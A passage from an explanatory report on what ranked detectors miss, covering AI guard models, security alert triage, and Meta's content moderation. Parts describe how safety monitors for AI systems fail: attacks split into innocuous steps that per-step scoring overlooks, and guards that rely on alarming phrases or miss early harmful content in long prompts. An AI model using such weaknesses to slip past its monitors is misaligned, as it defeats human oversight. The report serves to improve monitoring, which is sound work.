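Detectors learn from past failures, and the rarest kinds supply few examples. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, illustrates this with a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid them. Hate speech appears on fewer than one page in 1,000, and some forms are much rarer than others. The classifier's builders will probably think of racial hatred, but they may not think of hatred towards people with dwarfism, which the researchers also found online. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed, and would find about 1,000 false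 alarms on the way. The builders therefore have far more false alarms than misses to learn from. Retraining a detector only on cases that reviewers have read can make this worse, as a later section on tax audits explains.

Harm can also be spread over many steps that each look harmless, as in the phishing transcript described earlier. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is an attack, and it consists of steps attackers take twice as often as honest users. One such step raises the chance of an attack from 0.01% to 0.02%. If the steps are independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 9%. A monitor that scores each step separately would never go above 0.02%, so it would rank the whole attack among the safest-looking items.

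Sometimes the monitor lacks the context that makes an action harmful, such as whether a deleted database was live or a test copy. Giving it more text doesn't always solve this. *Safety Reconstructed* placed the harmful part of a prompt at different positions and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guard models became much less accurate when the harmful part came early in a long prompt, even though the prompt contained all the evidence they needed.

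Finally, a detector can be confidently wrong because it has learned a shortcut. *Safety Reconstructed* also fed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time. Many guards' scores jumped from low to near-certain as soon as an alarming phrase appeared. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict. WildGuard correctly classified only 77% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. A guard that relies on such phrases will put harmless items near the top of the queue, and it may give a very low score to a harmful request that avoids them.

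### Searching for confident mistakes

Researchers have studied "unknown unknowns", cases where a model is confident but wrong, for more than a decade. Errors on cases where the model was unsure are called "known unknowns", and reading the items with the most uncertain scores finds mostly these. In a queue sorted by the chance of harm, the unknown unknowns that matter most are harmful items with scores near zero.

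In an early experiment in 2011, Attenberg and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to find web pages that would fool two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. In the first version, people had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback, people mostly sent in harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because those were easier to find. The final version had a separate task for offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless, and it paid more for bigger mistakes, up to 50 cents when the classifier was completely confident and wrong.

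The comparison was a standard check, in which people read equal numbers of random pages from each band of confidence scores. For hate speech, 27% of the pages that the paid searchers submitted exposed an error, compared with 9% in the standard check. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that the searchers found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas the standard check mostly found near misses.

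These percentages show that ordinary people could easily find confident errors in a system that did well on standard tests, but not how common such errors were, because people chose the pages to fool the classifier. The errors also followed patterns. When the researchers trained a new model on some of the errors from the paid search, it classified the rest of them well but did poorly on the errors from the standard check. A model trained on the standard-check errors did poorly on those from the paid search. A team that studied only its detector's uncertain cases would therefore have learned little about its confident mistakes.

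Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues automated much of the search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016). In one of their four tests, they trained a model to tell cats from dogs using only black dogs and cats that weren't black. The model could separate them in training by colour alone, and it would then confidently label a white dog as a cat. The other tests used film reviews, sentences labelled as fact or opinion, and book reviews judged by a model trained on electronics reviews.

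Their method starts with the items that the model has confidently put in one class, such as "cat", with a score above 0.65. It sorts them into groups with similar features and scores, and gives each group a short description. A person labels one item from each group, and the method then repeatedly chooses the group with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus for groups with few labels. This is a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines because it divides a limited number of tries between options with unknown rewards. In the image test, it used many of its labels on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, where the model was often wrong, and few on white cats.

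With a budget to label 20% of the confident predictions, the method did better on the images than choosing items at random or choosing those with the least confident scores. It also beat picking the images least like the training data, an approach that needs access to that data, which this method doesn't. The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. Without useful features, no learning method would beat a blind search. The method was also tested with a much larger budget than the team has in the example of 100,000 outputs, where they can read only 0.5% of everything. If there were 500 groups, a method that starts by reading one item from each would use up the week's budget.

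Later work combined the two approaches. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* first learns simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then shows people a rule and challenges them to find a case that contradicts it. Recent guard models still make confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* measured how often guards were wrong while more than 90% confident. Qwen3Guard was the best in the study at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but it made substantially more of these errors than the researchers' own guard. A guard can therefore rank well on average and still place many harmful items near the bottom.

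### Do worse failures really score lower?

Severe failures can get high detector scores, and the best available data on severity and detection suggest that the most harmful text is often the most obvious. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 988 AI responses with severity labels checked by human experts. In the privacy category, for example, a general discussion of a violation is level 1, and instructions that someone could act on immediately are level 4. They then used seven detectors to classify the responses as harmful or not.

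| Detector | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Every detector caught far more of the severe responses than the mild ones. Three did somewhat worse at level 4 than at level 3, and Yin and colleagues suspect that the detectors' training data didn't cover the full range of severity. Similarly, Anthropic's self-assessment system showed higher agreement on high-priority conversations.

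The scores were much less useful for ordering harmful responses by severity. LlamaGuard3 and BingoGuard gave harmful responses an average probability above 0.9 at every severity level, so mild and severe ones would be mixed together near the top of the queue. Yin and colleagues also compared responses of different severity to the same question, using 279 questions. The order of the scores did not match the order of severity for 56 questions with LlamaGuard3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 with BingoGuard (20% to 29%). Severity can be predicted separately, though. When Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard to predict the severity level, it scored 78 out of 100 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, compared with 54 for GPT-4o given five examples.

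These results may not carry over to AI agents. The test defined severity largely by how explicit, detailed and approving a text is, and those qualities also make the text easier to detect. The harm from an agent's action depends much more on what the action affects. For example, a one-line command with no alarming words can destroy a company's records.

Even when a detector catches a larger share of severe failures than of mild ones, the severe failures it misses can account for most of the missed harm. Suppose a detector catches 20% of 1,000 failures with severity 1 and 95% of ten failures with severity 10,000. On average, it misses 800 mild failures, which add up to 800 units of harm, and half a severe failure, which adds 5,000.

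To learn how severity relates to score in its own traffic, a team needs a random sample from every score band, including items the detector never flagged. Cases that reviewers have already read can't replace this sample, because the scores determined which ones they read. Reviewers should rate severity without seeing the score, and at least some items need several raters. The people who labelled severity for Yin and colleagues agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The team can then compare the harm found per item read in each band, which is more useful than a correlation between severity and score because it shows where reviewers would find the most harm in their next hour of reading.

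Finding severe failures by random sampling can take a lot of reading. In group C of the example, a team would have to read about 50,000 random outputs to find ten severe failures, which would take almost two years at 500 a week. If the team sampled only the outputs with dangerous permissions, it would have to read about 1,330, which would take less than three weeks, but it would still know very little about the other 93,000.

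## What have security teams missed by ranking alerts?

Security teams were ranking alerts long before AI developers ranked transcripts, and researchers have since compared some of those alerts with the attacks that took place. Ranking does cause teams to miss some attacks, but the best-documented misses had other causes. Several attacks never raised an alert, and in one famous case staff received an urgent alert and didn't act on it.

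### How a security operations centre sorts alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and network for attacks. Its detection tools send alerts to a central system, where analysts work through them. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019). "Tier 1" analysts check alerts as they arrive and pass whatever they can't resolve to tier 2 analysts, who work out how far an attack has spread and may block an account or keep watching for more evidence.

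Tier 1 analysts rarely have time to check every alert. According to SANS, a security training organisation, a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need almost 94 analysts working without breaks to spend ten minutes on each. Its 2025 survey found that security operations centres leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. The vendor Prophet Security surveyed 250 security professionals and found that 28% of alerts went uninvestigated (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, 2026). In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. The 60% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't measure how many ignored alerts were real attacks.

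Many teams choose what to read by severity label. The person who writes a detection rule usually sets the label at the same time. Sigma, an open format for such rules, has five levels, from "informational" to "critical". The label describes the kind of attack that the rule looks for, so all the rule's alerts get the same label, however strong or weak the evidence is in each case. A rule can be "critical" and wrong almost every time. Its author also can't know whether an alert will concern a company's main database or a spare laptop. (Microsoft's labels, described earlier, are different because they mostly express confidence.)

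Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, measured how well severity labels rank real attacks above false alarms in eight collections of alerts. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect. The labels averaged 0.72, but they were almost perfect on two collections and close to useless on three. A team therefore can't assume its labels work without testing them against known attacks.

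### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues matched alerts to attacks at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. Much of its network is open to researchers around the world, so logins from other countries are normal. Between April 2018 and July 2022, the centre's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts, an average of about 87,000 per day of data.

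The researchers and the centre's analysts worked out what had caused the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards.

| Cause | Share of alerts | Number of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | 1,114 |
| Failed attempts | 27% | 3.9 million |
| Benign triggers | 49% | 7.1 million |
| Unknown | 24% | 3.4 million |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has an innocent explanation. Outside firms that the SOC had hired to probe its defences caused 2.7 million of them, and another 2.7 million were mostly notices that the monitor's own logging had failed. A detector can correctly report a network scan with high confidence when the SOC itself ordered the scan, so confidence that a rule has matched is a poor guide to whether anyone is attacking.

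The 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from only three attacks, one of which produced 1,101. The other two produced 13, or about one in every million alerts. Alert counts depend on how noisy an attacker is, which may have little to do with the damage.

The noisy attack took place in November 2021, when someone broke into a database server through an account with no password. The break-in raised no alert. Two minutes later, at 03:44, the attacker began scanning other machines from the server, and the alerts started. An analyst noticed at 07:11 and cut the server off. If the attacker had stayed quiet after getting in, the SOC might not have found out for a long time. The same attacker had also scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier, but the five alerts from those scans were too weak a signal to attract attention.

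Over the four years, the centre recorded 11 successful attacks. The network monitor detected seven. Users discovered two of the others, and the SOC learned of the last two from other tools or people. In all four attacks that the monitor missed, the attacker had taken over a legitimate account, and then leaked credentials, stole data, sent phishing emails or mined cryptocurrency. Reordering the monitor's alerts would not have found these attacks, because none of the alerts were about them.

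After the cryptocurrency case, the SOC wrote a rule for that kind of activity. When someone later used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, the rule raised a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts, and the SOC caught it.

The monitor's real record may be worse than seven out of 11, since the list contains only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Other attacks could be among the 3.4 million unexplained alerts, or could have raised no alert at all. However, the study covers only one SOC's network monitor, and the SOC also had tools that watched individual machines.

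### Which alarms do analysts ignore?

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21 people from seven security operations centres (SOCs). The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of his team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." The figure was his impression. The researchers concluded that most such alarms are benign triggers, in which legitimate activity matches a detection rule. In one example, a company sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting a table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the SOC couldn't switch the rule off.

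Analysts may not count an alarm as false if the tool worked as designed. This could explain why none of the 18 SOC staff whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed considered false positives a major problem, although five were seriously concerned about the volume of unfiltered alerts.

The people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed were most dismissive of alarms that came without an explanation. Some commercial tools have secret detection logic and provide only a one-sentence description, and one analyst said this uncertainty can lead a team not to act. Analysts also distrusted broad rules written hurriedly for new threats, and rules that look for particular internet addresses, which attackers can easily change. They trusted alarms more if the alarms combined several sources of evidence, especially if they had written the rules themselves.

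In effect, analysts rank alarms a second time, by how much they trust the source. This saves time when the distrust is deserved, but it can delay the response to a severe attack that only a distrusted tool has detected. Some SOCs also encourage quick dismissals by judging analysts on how many cases they close. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks may instead forward doubtful alarms to avoid looking incompetent or being fined.

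*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a system that ranks alerts by how analysts handled similar ones in the past. The system can learn from the analysts what is harmless in a particular company, but if they wrongly dismiss a type of alert, it can learn to do the same.

The researchers interviewed mostly people in the UK, whom they reached through their own contacts. The interviews are good evidence of why analysts stop trusting alarms, but the researchers didn't measure how many attacks analysts have missed because of this distrust.

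### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people from Target, a large American retailer. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. The thieves apparently got in with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and put card-stealing software on Target's tills. On 30 November they installed more software, to move the card data out of the company. Target's malware detector, made by FireEye, raised urgent alerts then and again when the thieves updated the software on 2 and 3 December. Target's antivirus program had also flagged the same server around 28 November.

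The data started leaving Target's network on 2 December. Target told Congress that it didn't know about the breach until the Department of Justice contacted it ten days later.

The Target breach was mainly a failure to act on a good alert. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, FireEye's software marked the alert as urgent, and Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed it and passed it to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Staff had about two days before any data left, and a higher place in the queue would probably have made little difference.

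False alarms may still have played a part. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought the team might have dismissed it if the system raised alarms often. FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned this function off. Experts quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and blocked email and web traffic. The article also mentions a breach at the retailer Neiman Marcus, where staff ignored almost 60,000 alarms they took for false positives.

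The Senate staff did not have a count of the other urgent alerts waiting in Minneapolis that week. If there were only a few, the team made a serious mistake. If there were hundreds and nearly all were false, the "urgent" label gave the team little reason to pick this one, and a better ranking might have helped.

### One per cent of what?

Security companies now often quote a figure about low-ranked alerts from Intezer, which sells an AI system that investigates every alert and so benefits if customers worry about the ones they skip. In *Alert fatigue is costing you* (2026), Intezer's Zev Schonberg summarises the company's analysis of more than 25 million customer alerts. Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational, rising to nearly 2% on endpoints such as laptops and servers. Schonberg estimates that for a typical organisation with 450,000 alerts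 a year, this means about 50 real threats that nobody investigates.

Some retellings turn this into a much more alarming claim. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that 1% of low-severity alerts were real, and that a business with 50,000 alerts a day might therefore miss 500 intrusions a day. The Hacker News gave the correct definition but then described 54 threats as 1% of 450,000 alerts, although 1% would be 4,500. Intezer's own page adds to the confusion by stating further down that 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real incidents.

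Schonberg's estimate of 50 threats fits the first definition much better. If 50 threats are 1% of all incidents, the organisation has about 5,000 incidents a year, which is 1.1% of its alerts. That is consistent with Intezer's statement that it passes fewer than 2% of alerts to a person. If 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real, 50 threats would mean that at most 2,600 of the 450,000 alerts were of this kind. That would be surprisingly few for a category that SOCs ignore because it is so large.

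About 99% of confirmed incidents had a label above "low", which is a good result for ranking by severity. Suppose half of the 450,000 alerts are low-severity. About one in 4,500 of these would be a real threat, and about one in 45 of the rest. At ten minutes an alert, an analyst would need on average 750 hours to find a threat among the low-severity alerts, but less than eight hours among the others. A team with too few analysts should start with the higher labels, unless the threats it would miss are about a hundred times as harmful as those it would find.

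Incidents with low labels could be more harmful. Schonberg argues that attackers keep their activity quiet enough to get low labels so they can stay inside a network longer. But Intezer's 1% only counts incidents, so it doesn't show how much damage they did.

The count of 50 threats also depends on the accuracy of Intezer's system. The Hacker News reports 98% accuracy, which would mean 9,000 wrong verdicts a year on 450,000 alerts. If one in 180 of those errors labeled a harmless low-severity alert as an attack, those mislabeled alerts would account for all 50 threats.

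Intezer also scanned computer memory after 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. The customers' endpoint protection had reported 51% of these as dealt with. An analyst who trusts such a report won't look at the alert, whatever its rank.

### Adding up weak alerts

Risk-based alerting is meant to catch attacks whose individual steps look minor. The software adds up the scores of all the alerts about one user or machine and notifies an analyst only when the total crosses a threshold. Anthropic's nightly grouping of misuse flags by organisation, described earlier, uses a similar idea.

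In the version sold by Splunk, a maker of SOC software, the author of each rule rates its impact and its confidence from 0 to 100. According to Splunk's *How are risk score calculated for RBA*, the risk score is

risk = impact × confidence / 100.

Splunk's example is a rule that detects a command for downloading code, with an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70. The other two rows are invented, and all three events happen on one laptop on the same day.

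| Event | Impact | Confidence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that downloads code | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| New administrator account | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Large upload to an unfamiliar site | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | | | 105 |

One of Splunk's standard alerts goes off when the total exceeds 100 within 24 hours, so an analyst would now look at this laptop, though none of the three events would have triggered it alone.

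The result depends heavily on the time window and the threshold. An attacker who waits two days before the upload never scores above 80 in any 24 hours, which is one reason some teams also add up scores over 7 or 30 days. A harmless backup program that triggers the upload rule five times scores 125. The formula gives one event at most 100, so a single catastrophic event can't exceed the threshold by itself. To catch one, a team needs either a separate alert or higher scores for its most important machines.

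Companies that use risk-based alerting have reported large improvements, such as an 80% cut in alerts. But a team can also cut its alerts by missing more attacks, so the reduction doesn't prove that detection improved. Uetz and colleagues, most of whom work at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, carried out the first systematic test. They turned the idea into a ranking of individual alerts, based on five signals:

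- the rule's severity label
- how many alerts the same machine had raised at around the same time
- how many different types of alert it had raised
- how rare the alert was
- how irregular its timing was

The number of different alert types within an hour was the best single signal, with an average AUROC of 0.87, and it did better than chance on all eight collections. Rarity did worse than chance on average, perhaps because attacks in some collections raised so many alerts that those alerts were no longer rare. Yang and colleagues had more success with rarity in Illinois, where they scored each machine by adding up the rarity of every type of alert it raised in a day. All three attacks they could test stood out, but that is a very small sample. A machine that raises many types of alert also scores highly on this measure, so variety may explain part of the success.

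A weighted combination of the five signals averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity labels alone. For each collection, the researchers set the weights using the other seven. At the Illinois centre, about 13,800 alerts a day were left for analysts after automatic blocking. If the same scores applied there, an attack alert would on average have about 3,900 false alerts ahead of it in a queue ranked by severity, and about 1,100 in the combined ranking. Nine analysts working eight hours a day, at ten minutes per alert, could read 432. An average attack alert would still go unread, although analysts could catch an attack that raises several alerts if just one of them ranked near the top.

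The test probably overstates the benefit for a SOC that has to respond quickly. All the attacks were simulated, and attack alerts made up between 1% and 98% of each collection, far more than the 0.01% in Illinois. The best version also used alerts that arrived after the one it was scoring. When Uetz and colleagues limited it to earlier alerts, its average fell to 0.75, hardly better than severity labels. A SOC could wait for later alerts, or keep updating the scores as they arrive, but either would give the attacker more time.

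Adding up alerts helps most when an attack leaves several traces on one machine, as the noisy database attack did by raising five types of alert. The Bitcoin miner raised only one alert, so it probably stood out on Yang and colleagues' measure because that type of alert was rare.

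## What do content platforms miss when they act on the most confident detections?

When a social-media company's detector is confident enough that a post breaks the rules, software removes the post without human review. Less certain cases may go into a queue for reviewers. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began requiring more confidence before it removed posts, and it has since published figures on its mistakes and on the violations that people still see.

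### How Meta orders its review queue

Meta lists three main factors that decide which posts people review first: severity, virality (how quickly people are sharing the post) and the likelihood of a violation. It describes severity as how likely the post is to lead to harm, online or offline. Taken literally, that is a probability of harm, which doesn't distinguish a post that will probably upset someone from one that will probably get someone killed. In practice, Meta says it prioritizes posts that could cause offline harm and posts that are spreading fast.

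This is close to the expected-harm rule described earlier, with the speed of sharing as a rough guide to how many people a post will reach. Meta doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a post that is probably an insult ranks above one that has a small chance of being a credible death threat.

Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts users had reported. Many of those posts were trivial or broke no rule, so reviewers had too little time for the worst material. The current review order is meant to fix that, but it applies only to posts that reach the queue.

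### What changed in January 2025

Meta announced its new approach on 7 January 2025 under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company would aim its proactive enforcement, the search for violations that nobody has reported, at illegal content and high-severity violations. For less severe violations it would rely more on users to report a problem first. Meta also

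- switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, while it worked on improving them
- gave other detectors more signals to work with
- raised the confidence thresholds for automatic removal
- required several layers of review before some removals.

Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) lists three areas where proactive enforcement shrank: violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment. The list comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse.

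The effect of the threshold change is hard to isolate because Meta made other changes too. It loosened its rules on speech about gender and sexual identity and dropped its US fact-checkers, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. It also began recommending more political posts, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). If abuse then rose, the cause could be weaker detection, looser rules or more political argument.

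### Wrongful removals avoided

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been wrong. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and noted reports that some of them had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

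Meta says it halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Worldwide, precision (here, the share of removals that were correct) was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% and 92% by mid-2026. Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but it removes less than 1% of posts, so this figure would be small even if many of the removals were wrong.

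Some of the improvement must have come from removing less. If the number of removals had stayed the same, lowering the share that were wrong from between 10% and 20% to about 10% would have cut mistakes by half at most. A 75% cut requires fewer removals too, unless Meta's US detectors improved much more than the rest. SMEX, a digital-rights group in the Middle East, also argues that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first 50% cut. It also reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018.

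Automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews, which drew the figures from Meta's own reports. (These probably cover only the three areas above, since Facebook removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam in a single quarter.) If 10% to 20% of the earlier removals and 10% of the later ones were wrong, Meta avoided roughly 1.8 to 5.3 million wrongful removals but left up roughly 12.5 to 16 million violations it would previously have removed, or between two and nine for each mistake avoided.

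The true number of violations left up for each post restored was probably lower, because some of the posts left up no longer broke the rules after January, and detectors for hate and bullying may have been wrong more often than Meta's average. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how serious the extra violations were, since leaving up two insults may be acceptable to restore one person's post, but leaving up two credible threats is not.

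Another of Meta's measures, the proactive rate, is the share of violating posts it acted on that it found before a user reported them. Social Media Today reported that this rate fell for bullying by 12% in the first quarter of 2025 and, in a later article, by 20% over the three quarters to September. The rate can fall much less than enforcement does. Ynetnews says that public reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million, which presumably counts reports that led to a removal. If so, total removals fell by 46%, from 38 million to 20.7 million, while the proactive rate fell only from 92% to 83%. A violation that neither a detector nor a user catches doesn't affect the rate.

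### Violent content on Facebook

To see what stayed up, Meta has a sample labelled and estimates prevalence, the share of views that land on violating posts. Prevalence has risen most clearly for violent and graphic content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines violations in this category as posts that glorify violence or celebrate suffering. Meta allows some other graphic material, behind a warning if necessary.

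| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Up (no figure in the announcement) | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the sample |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
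| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

Prevalence tripled in eighteen months, from about one view in 1,500 to one in 490. Meta accepts that its effort to avoid mistakes caused part of the rise in the first half of 2025, but how large a part is much harder to determine. The biggest jump came between the first and third quarters, when Meta was both removing less and changing how it labelled the sample, and Meta's announcements don't separate the effects of the two changes.

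A change in labelling alone can change the figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an earlier rise in the same category entirely to better training for the people who label the sample. If the 2025 training also taught reviewers to spot more violations, the 2024 figures were too low and the real increase was smaller than threefold. Meta could check by having its newly trained reviewers relabel some of the 2024 sample.

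The fall at the end of 2025 is the best evidence that detector settings matter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes it to adjustments in proactive detection. If that is right, one quarter's adjustments cut views of violent content by about a fifth, a larger change in percentage points than the rise in the first quarter of 2025. "Real world events" explains the rise that followed less well. A war or a massacre can increase how much violent footage people post, but how much of it others see also depends on how quickly Meta finds it. However, Instagram had a similar rise, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%, which makes a shared outside cause more plausible.

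None of these figures show whether Meta succeeded in concentrating on the worst violations. Prevalence gives a view of a murder video the same weight as a view of the mildest violation in the category. If Meta removed all the murder videos but left up more of the mild posts, prevalence could rise while harm fell, and it could equally fall while harm rose if Meta removed mild posts but left up more murder videos.

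Most other categories changed little. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, and Meta credits language models that it deployed "to close enforcement gaps". Its overall precision on Facebook stayed at about 91%. This is more encouraging than the cut in mistakes, which came partly from Meta removing less content.

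In March 2026 Meta said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence. If similar models search for nudity and label the sample used to measure prevalence, both may miss the same images, and measured prevalence would then fall further than actual prevalence.

### Threats against politicians

The CCDH tried to measure abuse independently. It collected nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, half from each party, in the six months before and after the January change. Language models classified the comments and were about 79% accurate in manual checks. The main finding was that violent threats had quadrupled. But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the rates are more informative than the counts.

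| | Comments before | Comments after | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Bullying grew only because there were more comments. Threats and hate each became about 70% more common per comment, a serious increase but well short of fourfold. The second period also began with a new administration in Washington, and angrier politics could explain some of the increase. For a politician reading the replies, though, the number of threats matters more than the rate.

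According to The Star, Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. That could be true even if the CCDH is right. Several thousand threats against a hundred people would barely change an average over everything people view on Facebook, and Meta had also narrowed what counts as hateful. Ynetnews adds that many comments cited in the study reportedly disappeared shortly before its publication. If Meta took them down for breaking its rules, its detectors and its users' reports had missed them for months.

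### Gaps between regions and languages

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded in April 2025 in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. The Board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not disclosed whether it had assessed their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to examine whether reducing automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries with armed conflicts or other crises.

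A single threshold can easily miss more hateful posts in one language than in another. Suppose a detector was trained on many German posts and few Arabic ones, and typically scores hateful posts at 0.9 in German and 0.7 in Arabic. If the company raised its threshold for automatic removal from 0.6 to 0.8, it would still remove most of the hateful German posts but would no longer remove most of the Arabic ones, and its worldwide precision might well rise.

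The most thorough evidence on language comes from Twitter, just before Elon Musk bought it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. The samples covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three trained native speakers labelled each tweet. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Explicitly violent tweets were no more likely to be gone than other hateful tweets, although there were too few of them to detect a small difference.

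The researchers then tested publicly available detectors on the sample. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language, and results were particularly poor outside the European languages. GPT-5.1, which is newer than the other models but no longer a leading one, reached high recall only with very low precision. The detectors did poorly in large part because crude insults resemble hate speech. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were offensive but attacked no protected group.

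The detectors were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At a base rate of 0.29%, a reviewer would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22 in that group, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. The other half were spread through the remaining 97%, at about one in 670.

Tonneau and colleagues used these scores to simulate a review queue, ranking tweets by a combination of predicted hatefulness and early engagement (likes, replies and shares). With the number of moderators the company reported for each language, the simulated reviewers prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". A large reduction required about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic,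 because Arabic had more tweets to review and the detector ranked them less well.

The simulation assumed that three people read every tweet, so a real team could probably review more tweets with the same staff. Twitter's private detectors may also have been better than the public ones. Even so, the study separates two problems that a global average combines. A weak detector ranks more of the Arabic hate far down the list, and a small team stops reading sooner. Hiring in proportion to each language's needs would help with both. The researchers estimate that preventing 80% of the engagement in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue.

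Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), newer ones cover the languages of 98% of people online and recognize more regional slang and code words. One new system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught. But Meta has not published accuracy by language, and a model can perform poorly in a language it covers.

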